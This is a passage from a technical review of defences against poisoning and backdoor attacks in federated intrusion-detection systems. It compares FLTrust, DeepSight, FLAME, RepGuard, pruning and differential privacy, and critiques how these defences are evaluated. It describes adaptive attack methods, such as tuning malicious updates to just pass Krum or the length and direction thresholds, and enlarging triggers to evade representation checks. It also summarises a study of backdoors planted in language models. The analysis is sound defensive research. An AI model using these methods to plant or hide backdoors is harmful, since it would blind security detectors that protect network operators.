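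*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) splits each update into shares held by two servers, which can run rules such as Krum with the same results as on visible updates. In the PVBRF-ID experiments, an attacker with one server's shares could infer nothing about a site's traffic, as the mathematics guarantees. With both servers' shares, the attacker did as well as with plain updates. The protection therefore depends on the servers not colluding, so a federation has to find two operators that its members trust not to share data with each other.

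Some rules are harder to run this way than others. Krum needs mostly additions and multiplications, while a trimmed mean has to compare and sort values for every parameter. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that comparisons on shared values are much more demanding, which is why earlier private systems used distance-based rules. The trimmed mean, which did best against the backdoor in Aljumaily and colleagues' test, is therefore one of the hardest rules to combine with privacy. Choffrut, Sirdey and Guerraoui (2023) did compute a trimmed mean on encrypted updates in *SABLE*, which they describe as the first system of its kind, but they note that such computation is heavy for large models.

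Some systems reduce overhead by checking only the length of each update separately. *ScionFL* (2022) notes that ELSA, a two-server system of this kind, can't run trimmed mean, median or Krum, and argues that it misses stronger attacks because detecting them requires examining all the updates together.

Even distance-based rules can be slow. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them to the median length and adds noise. Zhang and colleagues put the server time for a private version of FLAME at 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for one round with 32 clients and a standard image model. To speed up such rules, they multiply every update by the same random matrix, which shortens it from millions of values to far fewer while roughly preserving the distances between updates. The servers filter the shortened updates and then average the full updates of the accepted clients. Because the distances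 are approximate, a malicious update may pass the filter, so the system also clips the accepted updates.

PVBRF-ID's servers and sites exchanged 1.72 mebibytes per round, 19 times what the sites would upload under FedAvg. That is little for an office connection but could strain a satellite link to a remote wellhead. The true overhead is also uncertain, because the researchers replaced four cryptographic components with idealised stand-ins, including the step that compares a value with the threshold.

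In *SecureDyn-FL*, Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026) combine encrypted updates with an audit that tracks each client's updates over time. They report up to 99.0% accuracy on the N-BaIoT dataset and consistently better results than competing defences. In the abstract, they describe the audit as a way to detect "stealthy and adaptive" poisoning, but their threat model excludes sophisticated adaptive attacks and colluding clients. It is therefore unclear how well the system would work against an attacker who had studied it.

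### Attackers who know the rule

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who wants to lower accuracy and knows the reference and both thresholds. The attacker reverses an honest update, adjusts it until it barely passes the direction test, and scales it to 95% of the maximum length. The table gives macro-F1 when two or three of the ten sites are attackers.

| Combining rule | Two attackers | Three attackers |
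|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Length limit only | 0.398 | 0.039 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.649 | 0.597 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| PVBRF-ID with clipping | 0.665 | 0.641 |

PVBRF-ID never rejected these attackers, because they had designed their updates to be accepted. It protected the model by limiting their influence. If the servers accept all ten sites, three attackers can together move the average by up to 1.05 times the length of the reference. Clipping lowers that maximum to 0.3 times, which is consistent with the improvement from 0.571 to 0.641.

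Multi-Krum's lead is less convincing because the attack targeted PVBRF-ID's thresholds, and multi-Krum faced only a reversed, enlarged update that was easy to recognise. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to test attacks designed for distance-based rules. Their own system, PVBRF-ID, also scored higher at first because an earlier version of the attacker didn't exploit the tolerance in the direction test. Correcting this lowered its macro-F1 by another 0.075 with three attackers.

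An adaptive attacker can also corrupt the reference against which updates are compared. When the previous round's average replaced the root set as the reference, two attackers steered it towards their own updates. The system then rejected 85% of honest updates, and macro-F1 fell to 0.012, lower than with no defence.

For backdoors, Fenaux and colleagues assumed an even stronger attacker who sees every honest update before sending its own. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and designed a specific attack for each defence. Against a length limit, each malicious update simply has exactly the maximum length. Against Krum, the malicious clients all send the same update, so the distances between them are zero. If Krum still doesn't select it, they move it towards the honest mean until it does:

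$$u'=\alpha\,u_{\text{malicious}}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar u_{\text{honest}}$$

The attacker finds the largest $\alpha$ that works by simulating Krum. This keeps as much of the backdoor as the rule will accept.

Further training on a little clean data can't remove a deeply embedded backdoor without harming ordinary accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues therefore paired it with a combining rule, since a backdoor weak enough to pass the rule should also be weak enough for the extra training to remove. The table shows how many of the 20 clients had to be malicious to break each defence.

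| Combining rule | Attackers needed, rule alone | Attackers needed, with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 1 |
| Length limit | 1 | 4 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 |

Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three kinds of distance and keeps the best 30%. Median of means averages the updates within random groups of clients, then takes the median of those averages for each parameter. Median of means failed in both columns because small shifts in every parameter added up to a large one. Trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time, so the same attack might defeat it. Fenaux and colleagues didn't test trimmed mean. Aljumaily and colleagues didn't test a backdoor designed to survive it, so trimmed mean's ASR of 5.4% holds only for an attacker who ignores the defence.

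"More than 8" means that a defence wasn't counted as broken with eight attackers, the most tested, but the backdoor could still work some of the time. The team appears to have counted a defence as broken once the attack success rate (ASR) reached about 50%. With eight attackers, the ASR was still 14% for FLAME with extra training, 27% for Krum and 36% for Multi-Metrics. Ordinary backdoors mostly reached only 3% to 4% against the same defences, so much of the remaining ASR was probably due to the adaptive attack. If an intrusion detector performed the same way, an intruder whose first triggered attack raised an alarm would have a fair chance of getting one of the next few past it.

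The protection also lowers accuracy. FLAME alone scored 82.2% on ordinary images with two attackers, but FLAME with extra training scored 74.9% with eight attackers. With non-IID data, all three successful combinations still worked, with accuracies between 70% and 74%.

An attacker who can read all the honest updates is unrealistic in most federations, so the small numbers in the middle column overstate the danger of a typical intruder. A defence that holds against this attacker should also hold against weaker ones, provided the attacks tested were close to the best possible. The team argues that the best attack on a combining rule is also the best attack on that rule with extra training, but it can't show that its own attacks were the best. The experiments used only images, and a traffic detector with a few thousand parameters may leave less room to hide a backdoor. On MNIST, a simpler set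 of handwritten digits with a smaller model, breaking FLAME alone took eight attackers instead of two.

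## Clean reference data, model repair and how these defences were tested

A server that can only compare clients with each other has no independent way to tell which to trust. A root set partly solves this by giving the server a clean reference update, which PVBRF-ID uses to accept or reject each client. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) had used such an update years earlier to decide how much weight to give each client.

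### Weighting clients by trust

Let $u_0$ be the server's own update and $u_i$ the update from client $i$. The client's trust score is the cosine similarity between the two, or zero if the similarity is negative:

$$t_i=\max\big(0,\;\cos(u_i,u_0)\big)$$

The server rescales every update to the length of its own and then averages them, weighted by trust:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i$$

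The formula ignores how much data each client has, so a client gains nothing by lying about it.

A hypothetical model has two parameters, one for detecting ordinary floods and one for responding to a trigger. The server's own update is (1, 0).

| Client | Update | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 0) | 1.0 | (1, 0) |
| Sign flipping | (−1, 0) | 0 | Excluded |
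| Scaled backdoor | (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

A plain average of the three updates would move the trigger parameter by 2.67, while FLTrust moves it by 0.30. The reversed update has no effect, but the backdoored one keeps some influence because that client also learned to detect floods, and this part of its update agrees with the server's.

Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues chose this because they expect short updates to come mostly from honest clients. The rule would also help an attacker who keeps a backdoor update short to avoid attention. In one of their tests, a version that only shortened updates did almost as well.

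FLTrust was tested on five image datasets and one set of phone sensor readings, with 20% of clients malicious and a root set of 100 examples. The backdoor attackers multiplied their updates by the number of clients. The attack success rate (ASR) was at most 3% with FLTrust, but reached 96% with trimmed mean on CIFAR-10. The sensor data are the most similar to flow records, because each example is a row of 561 features and the trigger sets every twentieth feature to zero. On the sensor data, the ASR was 81% with FedAvg, 36% with trimmed mean, 3% with Krum and 1% with FLTrust.

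These results are good, but the attacker got most of its strength from multiplying its update, which FLTrust's rescaling cancels. Cao and colleagues also designed an attacker who knows the method, and FLTrust withstood it even when 40% or more of the clients were malicious. However, that attacker aimed to lower accuracy, and they didn't test one who shapes a backdoor to earn a high trust score.

They also prove that the trained model stays within a certain distance of the best possible one, however many clients are malicious. The main error term shrinks with the square root of the root set's size, so halving that term takes four times as many examples. The proof assumes that the clients' data and the root set come from the same distribution and that the loss has a single minimum. A neural network trained by sites with different traffic meets neither condition.

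The root set's mix of classes matters more than its size. In a test on handwritten digits with non-IID clients, Cao and colleagues increased the share of the root set made up of one digit. The table shows the share of digits that the model misclassified.

| Share of the root set from one class | No attack | Adaptive accuracy-lowering attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
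| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |

A root set of traffic is hard to balance. One common dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, has nine attack classes but is 96% benign, so 100 flows drawn from it at random would include about four attacks. The server's update would contain almost nothing about most attack classes, and a site that had recorded one of those attacks might get little trust. The operator could deliberately collect more attack flows, but only for attacks it already knows.

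### What the output layer reveals

Some servers have no clean data. DÏoT, for example, automatically starts a new model whenever a new device type appears, and its server has no recordings of that device. Two older defences work without a root set. *FLAME* (2021) combines grouping, clipping and noise. In *DeepSight* (2022), Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues try to infer what kind of data each client trained on.

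A model's output layer has one unit for each possible answer. In DÏoT, each answer is a packet symbol. Training on an example changes the unit for the correct answer most, so the total change in a unit gives a rough idea of how often that answer occurred in the client's data. For unit $i$, with bias $b_i$ and weights $w_{ih}$, DeepSight calculates

$$E_i=|\Delta b_i|+\sum_h|\Delta w_{ih}|,\qquad C_i=\frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

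It then counts the units whose $C_i$ is above a set fraction of the client's largest value. That fraction is 1% or one divided by the number of answers, whichever is larger. A low count means the client trained mostly on a few answers, as an attacker who concentrates on a backdoor would. DeepSight marks the update as suspicious if the count is no more than half the median for all clients.

With four possible answers, the fraction is a quarter, so a unit counts if its $E_i$ is more than half the largest. An honest client with changes of 4, 3, 3 and 3 has a count of four, while a malicious client with changes of 9, 3, 2 and 2 has a count of one. Scaling the update wouldn't help the attacker, because it multiplies all four changes equally.

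Before rejecting any client, DeepSight groups clients that seem to have similar data, partly by feeding random inputs to their models and comparing the outputs. If at least a third of a group is suspicious, the server drops the whole group. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, so an attacker can't scale up a weaker backdoor that passes the filter.

Rieger and colleagues tested this on real traffic from homes and offices. In the main experiment, they divided the traffic recorded from one type of weather station among 100 simulated clients. A quarter of the clients were malicious, and Mirai traffic made up half of their training data.

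| Defence | Mirai traffic passed as benign | Benign traffic passed as benign | Malicious share of the updates it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | None removed |
| Krum | 100% | 84.0% | 24.2% |
| Clipping and noise | 14.8% | 82.3% | None removed |
| FLAME | 0% | 100% | 59.5% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 100% | 100% |

FLAME appears in the study under its earlier name, FLGuard. It removed all 25 malicious clients but also 17 of the 75 honest ones, so 59.5% of the clients it removed were malicious. Krum chose a single update, which came from an attacker.

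Another experiment shows why DeepSight needs both parts. The attackers tried to hide either one type of Mirai activity or all 13, and the researchers averaged the ASR over nine device types.

| Defence | One type of activity | All 13 types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 43.9% |
| Clipping only | 87.5% | 11.5% |
| Filtering only | 0% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0% | 1.1% |

The filter detected the narrow backdoor but not the broad one, which was harder to plant and which clipping mostly removed. When only 5% of the attackers' data was poisoned, the filter detected none of their updates, but clipping still prevented the backdoor.

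These are some of the best results for any defence tested on network traffic, but like the results for the original attack on DÏoT, they don't show whether the detector still caught other attacks.

DeepSight's count also depends on the detector having many output classes. In a detector that only chooses between "benign" and "attack", standard training changes the two output units by equal and opposite amounts, so every client has a count of two and the count can't separate honest clients from malicious ones. An operator with such a detector would have to rely on the rest of DeepSight.

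### Repairing the finished model

FLTrust, FLAME and DeepSight need to examine individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. Model repair avoids this problem because the server applies it to the shared model after training.

The usual method is pruning. A neuron is one of the units inside a network, and it responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. The server runs its clean root set $R$ through the model and computes each neuron's average activation:

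$$a_j=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h_j(x)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is how strongly neuron $j$ responds to flow $x$. If a trigger never occurs in clean traffic, the backdoor may depend on neurons that clean traffic hardly activates. The server removes the least active neurons first and stops when accuracy on clean data starts to fall.

*FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2024) changes weights instead of deleting neurons. It finds input neurons with low activation on clean data and reverses the changes that training made to their weights. If training raised such a weight from 0.2 to 0.5, reversing the change gives −0.1. The neuron's contribution through that weight then changes sign, whereas pruning would only remove the contribution.

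*Mitigating backdoor attacks in Federated Learning based intrusion detection systems* (Zukaib and Cui, 2025) proposes adjusting neuron weights.

Clean data is again the weak point of repair. If the root set contains no worm traffic, a neuron that responds only to worms will look as inactive as one that responds only to a trigger, and the server can't distinguish them. Pruning could then remove the detector's ability to catch worms, and accuracy on the root set wouldn't reveal the loss. A trigger that resembles ordinary traffic causes the opposite problem, because its neurons look active. This is probably why pruning random forests almost removed the backdoor on one of Bachl and colleagues' two datasets but not on the other.

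*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) warns that pruning may work less well against attackers who plan for it, for example by training the backdoor into neurons the model needs to classify ordinary traffic. In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (2024), Shi, Ji and colleagues report that pruning, robust aggregation and differential privacy were all inadequate against their backdoor.

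### Scoring clients by internal representations

The server can also use clean data to inspect the internals of each client's model during training. A network transforms a flow's features layer by layer, and the values in its last hidden layer are its internal representation of the flow. If a client trained on mislabelled floods, its model may represent the floods in the clean data differently from an honest client's model. *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) and *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) also present defences based on internal representations.

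Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, built a defence of this kind, RepGuard, and tested it under stricter conditions than usual. The server trains a reference model on its root set and gives client $i$ the score

$$s_i=w_r\cos(\bar\phi_i,\bar\phi_0)+w_\ell\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_0)+w_a\,\text{acc}_i$$

The first term compares the average representation of each class in the client's model, $\bar\phi_i$, with that in the reference model, $\bar\phi_0$. The second compares the two models' raw output scores $z$, and the third is the client's accuracy on the root set. The three weights add up to 1. With $N$ clients and at most $f$ attackers, the server keeps the $N-2f$ clients with the highest scores. For example, it keeps six out of ten clients if at most two are malicious. It then mixes the average of their updates with its own update, a step called root anchoring.

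RepGuard takes all three measurements on clean flows, where a backdoored model is meant to behave normally. RepGuard can therefore find a backdoor only if learning the backdoor also disturbs how the model handles ordinary traffic.

### Small triggers and large ones

Tusar and Sazid used three public datasets: CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 13 classes, NF-ToN-IoT with seven and NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 with ten. They split each dataset among ten clients, normally with a Dirichlet α of 0.3 and up to two attackers, and ran every configuration with six random seeds. The malicious clients used both sign flipping and a backdoor whose trigger added a fixed amount to the first few features of a flow. The features were standardised, so a trigger magnitude of 1 should mean one standard deviation.

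With a strong trigger of magnitude 5, the results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 were as follows.

| Combining rule | Macro-F1 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.296 | 95.0% |
| FLTrust | 0.626 | 93.0% |
| RepGuard | 0.683 | 96.7% |

Both defences more than doubled macro-F1 but had no measurable effect on the backdoor, so an operator who watched only macro-F1 would have concluded that they worked.

The researchers then varied only the trigger's size. At magnitude 0.5, the ASR was 10% under RepGuard, 23% under FLTrust and 40% without a defence. From magnitude 2 upwards, it was close to 100% in all three cases. A likely reason is that a flood with a small trigger still looks much like the floods that honest sites label correctly, so learning the backdoor interferes with ordinary detection. A large trigger moves the flow to a region where honest sites have little or no data, so the model can learn a separate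 rule there without any change that a clean root set would reveal.

Tusar and Sazid conclude that these defences make attacks harder by forcing attackers to use larger triggers, which are easier to detect. That seems plausible for network traffic, where a shift of several standard deviations may be conspicuous or impossible to send. But they edited feature tables and didn't test whether anyone would notice the trigger.

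At magnitude 1, between these extremes, the ASR depended on how different the clients' data were.

| Combining rule | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 86% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| RepGuard | 48% | 64% | 58% | 94% |

RepGuard helped most when clients' data differed most, and hardly at all when clients were similar. Robust combining rules usually show the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that root anchoring matters more when few honest updates are useful. In a separate test, removing root anchoring raised the attack success rate against RepGuard from 49% to 71%.

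But these percentages are rough. FLTrust's ASR at magnitude 1 is 98–99% in tests with two attackers and 58% in the comparison of attacker types. The paper doesn't explain the gap, though the number of attackers or the amount of data may have differed. Training also lasted only three to five rounds, while Cao and colleagues trained for at least 1,000, so it is unclear how well the backdoor would work in a federation that runs for months.

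Tusar and Sazid list trimmed mean and Krum among their baselines, but their tables give no results for either. In the PVBRF-ID experiments, trimmed mean largely stopped a backdoor that a defence with a root set let through. The finding that nothing stops a strong trigger therefore applies to FLTrust and the versions of RepGuard, but not necessarily to every combining rule.

### The dataset where the defences helped

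The strong trigger didn't defeat the defences on every dataset. On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the ASR fell from 99.9% with FedAvg to 58.6% with FLTrust and 40.0% with RepGuard+, an extended version of RepGuard. The improvement over FedAvg is statistically clear for FLTrust, but the difference between FLTrust and RepGuard+ could be due to chance.

Part of the improvement may have little to do with the backdoor. A detector that labelled every flow benign would have a macro-F1 of about 0.098 on this dataset, with an F1 of 0.98 on the benign class and zero on the other nine. Its ASR would be 100% without any trigger. Undefended FedAvg scored barely higher, at 0.123, so it probably missed most attacks even without the trigger. The defended models scored between 0.157 and 0.212, and may have caught more triggered attacks because they caught more attacks overall.

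The pattern was reversed on NF-ToN-IoT, where the ASR was 33% without a defence and about 100% with every defence. Tusar and Sazid attribute this to the undefended model being a weak classifier. Both results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the share of untriggered attacks that each model classifies as benign.

### Noise for privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

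$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each training example's gradient and adds random noise. This seems like it should defend against backdoors, because a model that depends little on any one flow should depend little on a poisoned one.

This bound weakens when attackers use many poisoned flows, because the ε in the exponent grows to $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ flows. With ε = 0.32, a single flow can make an outcome at most 1.4 times as likely, apart from the small δ. With 100 poisoned flows, the factor is $e^{32}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. A malicious client can also skip the noise, because it controls its own training.

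Tusar and Sazid's measurements on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fit this reasoning.

| ε | Macro-F1 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | 0.654 | 90% |
| 2.14 | 0.637 | 77% |
| 0.73 | 0.653 | 78% |
| 0.32 | 0.623 | 73% |

Strong privacy only slightly reduced the detector's performance, so a federation may want it for its own sake, but about three quarters of the triggered attacks still evaded detection.

A server can instead clip whole updates and add noise to their average, which limits each client's influence rather than each flow's. In Rieger and colleagues' test, this reduced the attack success rate to 14.8%, but the detector then raised false alarms on 17.7% of benign traffic, too many for practical use.

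### Four testing faults that flatter a defence

Tusar and Sazid set out to remove several faults that they had found in earlier experiments, including a previous version of their own.

Researchers usually standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these from the whole dataset, information about the test traffic leaks into training. Suppose flows in the training data send 10 kilobytes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the test data include data thefts that send 1,000 kilobytes each. If the researchers use only the training data, each theft gets a value of 198, far outside anything the model has seen. If thefts make up 4% of the combined data and the researchers use all of it, the value drops to about 5. The detector then seems to cope with unusual traffic better than it would on a live network, where researchers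 can't include future attacks in the calculation.

Taking the root set from the clients' own data makes honest models easier to tell from malicious ones than they would be in a real federation, where the server wouldn't have these flows. Honest clients have already trained on some of the flows that the server uses to judge them, so their models do unusually well on those flows. Tusar and Sazid kept their root set of at least 1,024 flows separate from client data, as Cao and colleagues had, but in both studies the root set came from the same dataset as the clients' data. An operator's own traffic would probably match the clients' data less well, and the digit experiment shows how badly FLTrust can fail when the root set has the wrong mix of classes.

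Many studies also run each experiment only once. RepGuard's average ASR of 49% in one test had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so a single run could easily have given 20% or 75%, and a researcher who got the lower figure would have reported a successful defence. In Tusar and Sazid's pilot, RepGuard's ASR for α = 0.1 was 36% with three seeds, but it rose to 48% with six. The pilot also suggested a large, significant advantage on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, which disappeared with more seeds. Six seeds are still few when results vary this much.

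The last fault is giving the defence the attacker's trigger. The server adds the trigger to its clean flows and penalises any client whose model then classifies them as benign. When Tusar and Sazid added this check to RepGuard, the ASR fell from 49% to 12%, with no loss of macro-F1. A real server doesn't know the trigger, so 12% is only a best case for such a check.

Tusar and Sazid go further and argue that earlier near-zero success rates for this family of defences relied on knowing the trigger. That claim is too broad, because FLTrust and DeepSight both reported near-zero rates without that knowledge. Those two results have other explanations, such as attackers who multiplied their updates or a backdoor with no separate trigger. Tusar and Sazid measured only the effects of trigger knowledge and extra seeds. They didn't put the leaked test data or the overlapping root set back in to see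 how much each had inflated the results.

### A failed copy of P4P

Thai, Tran and colleagues published P4P in 2026 as a defence for federated intrusion detection with non-IID data. The server checks each client model's responses to a set of probe inputs against a trusted reference. It also filters updates by length, looks for anomalies and keeps a record of suspicion over time. They reported that P4P improved accuracy.

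Tusar and Sazid couldn't get the code for P4P, so they rebuilt it from the published description. Their version had a macro-F1 of 0.275 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, slightly below FedAvg's 0.296, and 0.074 on NF-ToN-IoT. The attack success rate was at least 99% on both datasets.

This doesn't refute P4P, because the description left out some settings and Tusar and Sazid had to choose them. They think that their version rejected honest clients with unusual traffic, which different thresholds might have avoided. The bad result could come from the method, the missing settings or a mistake in the rebuilding, and the experiment can't separate these. They rightly don't claim to have beaten P4P. But the failure does show that nobody outside the original team can currently check P4P's results, which is a reason for operators to be cautious.

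### Datasets, client splits and attackers

Better testing can't fix problems with the datasets. Tusar and Sazid's sample of NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 had only five worm flows, but the worm class counts for a tenth of macro-F1. If only one of those flows is in the test data, detecting or missing it can change macro-F1 by up to 0.1, more than twice RepGuard+'s lead of 0.041 over FLTrust on that dataset.

A flooding attack produces thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. The detector can then score well by recognising an attack it has already seen, and Tusar and Sazid's precautions probably don't prevent this. A high score may also depend heavily on the network used for testing, since Atif and Ali's detectors missed nearly all attacks on one unfamiliar network.

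The clients are mostly artificial too. After a Dirichlet split, every client's benign flows still come from the same network. RepGuard compares class averages, so in a real federation it might reject an honest clinic because the clinic's ordinary traffic doesn't resemble the server's, and testing with a Dirichlet split can't reveal this. Rieger and colleagues used traffic from several real homes and offices but divided it among as many as 200 simulated clients. The phone sensor data in Cao and colleagues' study came from 30 real people, each treated as one client, but they aren't network traffic.

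Raj and colleagues, in their survey of robust federated learning, add that studies use different datasets, splits, attacks and metrics, which makes it hard to compare defences or judge their practical value. For example, readers can't rank DeepSight against RepGuard, because DeepSight was tested on Mirai traffic in a model that predicts packets, and RepGuard was tested on edited flow records in a classifier.

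Few studies test a defence against an attacker who has seriously tried to beat it. Nguyen and colleagues observed in their 2023 survey that most defences address known attacks, and that an attacker who knows about a defence can get around it. The evaluation of DeepSight did include several adaptive attackers. One trained without changing the output layer, to avoid detection by the count, but couldn't learn the backdoor even with 100,000 passes over its data.

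Tusar and Sazid's adaptive attacker was weaker. It tried to keep its representations of clean traffic close to those of the global model, which differs slightly from the model RepGuard uses for comparison, one trained on the root set. Its ASR against RepGuard was 39%, compared with 40% for the ordinary attacker, and it also did worse than the ordinary attacker against FLTrust. Tusar and Sazid interpret the RepGuard result as a sign that hiding from the filter conflicts with planting the backdoor. That may be true, but the ordinary attacker could have raised its ASR to nearly 100% just by using a larger trigger.

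## Are these attacks harder to defend against than accuracy-lowering poisoning?

"Harder to defend against" can mean at least four things: harder to notice, to prevent, to remove once found, or to prove absent from a detector that seems to work. An attack that is hard to defend against in one of these ways isn't always hard in the others. The poisoned examples that Nassiri and colleagues placed in a model's context hardly changed its accuracy, so an operator would struggle to notice them but could remove them just by deleting them.

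The usual argument that these attacks are harder to defend against has five premises: ordinary tests don't reveal the attack, the defender doesn't know the trigger, backdoor updates resemble honest ones, differences between clients help hide malicious updates, and evasion leaves nothing in training to inspect. All five are at least partly true, but some also apply to accuracy-lowering poisoning, so those can't explain why backdoors would be harder to defend against.

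### Ordinary tests don't show the attack

Suppose an operator tests a detector on 100,000 labelled flows, 10,000 of them floods. The clean detector catches 95% of the floods and classifies 98% of the other flows correctly. In one case, poisoning lowers the share of floods it catches to 60%. In another, an attacker plants a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur in the test flows.

| Detector | Floods missed | Other errors | Accuracy |
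|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500 | 1,800 | 97.7% |
| Recall for floods lowered to 60% | 4,000 | 1,800 | 94.2% |
| Backdoor | 500 | 1,800 | 97.7% |

The fall in recall lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. If the flows are independent, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by only about 0.05 points, so the operator can be sure that the detector got worse. The backdoor doesn't lower the measured accuracy, even if it lets every triggered flood through, and testing more flows of the same kind wouldn't expose it. A benign flow that happens to contain the trigger wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because "benign" is the correct verdict for it.

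Muallem and colleagues propose looking for a fall in the malicious client's own accuracy. A backdoor attack probably wouldn't produce that signal either, because the client keeps the correct labels on its ordinary traffic.

But this contrast depends on how common the attacked class is. If only 100 of the 100,000 flows were floods, the same fall in recall would lower accuracy by 0.035 percentage points, which is less than chance variation. The operator would have to check recall for each class to notice it. In the experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, two malicious sites that relabelled all their attack traffic as benign lowered FedAvg's macro-F1 from 0.706 to 0.689, while the backdoor lowered it to 0.693. An operator who trains the federation only once couldn't tell the two attacks apart by macro-F1.

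A fall in accuracy also isn't proof of poisoning, since non-IID data alone nearly halved recall in Villegas-Ch's experiment. Noticing the damage after training may be too late. NIST (2025) considers detection during testing or deployment less desirable, and many defences against accuracy-lowering poisoning therefore try to prevent it during training.

### The defender doesn't know the trigger

A defender can test for lower accuracy with ordinary labelled traffic but needs the trigger to test for a backdoor. When Tusar and Sazid gave their defence the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 49% to 12%.

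Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examines whether an attacker could make a trigger impossible to work out, in the way that a cryptographic key is. Let $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker plants the backdoor with a set $S$ of training examples whose labels depend on $V$. After training, let $B$ be 1 if the backdoor activates on an input. Then

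$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),\,x)$$

is a program that recognises the trigger. If the backdoor fails on at most 5% of triggered inputs and activates on at most 5% of the others, this program is wrong at most 5% of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good program. A trigger rule too complex to learn this way is also too complex to plant this way.

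Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which sequences were triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attackers' models applied it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret random weights, both sides were only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

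The obstacle is therefore getting examples of the trigger. In another test, the defender had no examples and used an existing search method to find inputs that might activate the backdoor. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as it did with correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed.

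An intrusion detector's operator might get real examples by investigating a break-in detected some other way, but these would help only against later intrusions. The proof also covers only triggers that enter through the labels, so it doesn't apply to a client that writes a backdoor directly into its parameters, or to Severi and colleagues' clean-label attack.

### Backdoor updates resemble honest ones

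The backdoor got past Aljumaily and colleagues' filter because its updates looked honest. But this resemblance also limits what the attacker can do. Fenaux and colleagues describe this limit with two thresholds on δ, the distance between malicious and honest updates. A robust combining rule stops backdoors with a δ above $\delta_1$, and further training on clean data removes those with a δ below $\delta_2$. Against both defences together, the attacker needs

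$$\delta_2\le\delta\le\delta_1$$

If $\delta_1$ is smaller than $\delta_2$, no such δ exists. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that a good combination of defences can achieve this, but they haven't proved it. Some triggered inputs got past even their best combinations.

Tusar and Sazid also found that their adaptive attacker gained nothing by imitating honest clients more closely. When they varied the strength of the imitation by a factor of 40, the attack success rate against RepGuard stayed between 39% and 44%.

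Accuracy-lowering attacks, like backdoors, can use small, inconspicuous updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes attacks that push the model slightly in the same harmful direction every round. Each push is hard to detect, but together they eventually ruin training under most older robust aggregation rules.

They also designed a "mimic" attack, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. No inspection of updates can identify the attack because the copies are valid, but they give that client's data too much weight. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The table gives accuracy in percent.

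| Combining rule | IID data | Non-IID data | Non-IID data with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median of each parameter | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result away from a starting estimate. With bucketing, the server first averages the updates in random pairs, which makes its inputs more alike but can double the share of inputs that contain malicious data.

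Plain averaging did better against this attack than Krum and both medians. These robust rules caused most of the damage by favouring the client that the attackers had copied. The attack was nearly harmless when clients had similar data, so it depends on differences between clients' data.

### Differences between clients give cover

A server can't always tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. People often cite this as a reason backdoors are hard to stop, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it also limits defenses against accuracy-lowering attacks.

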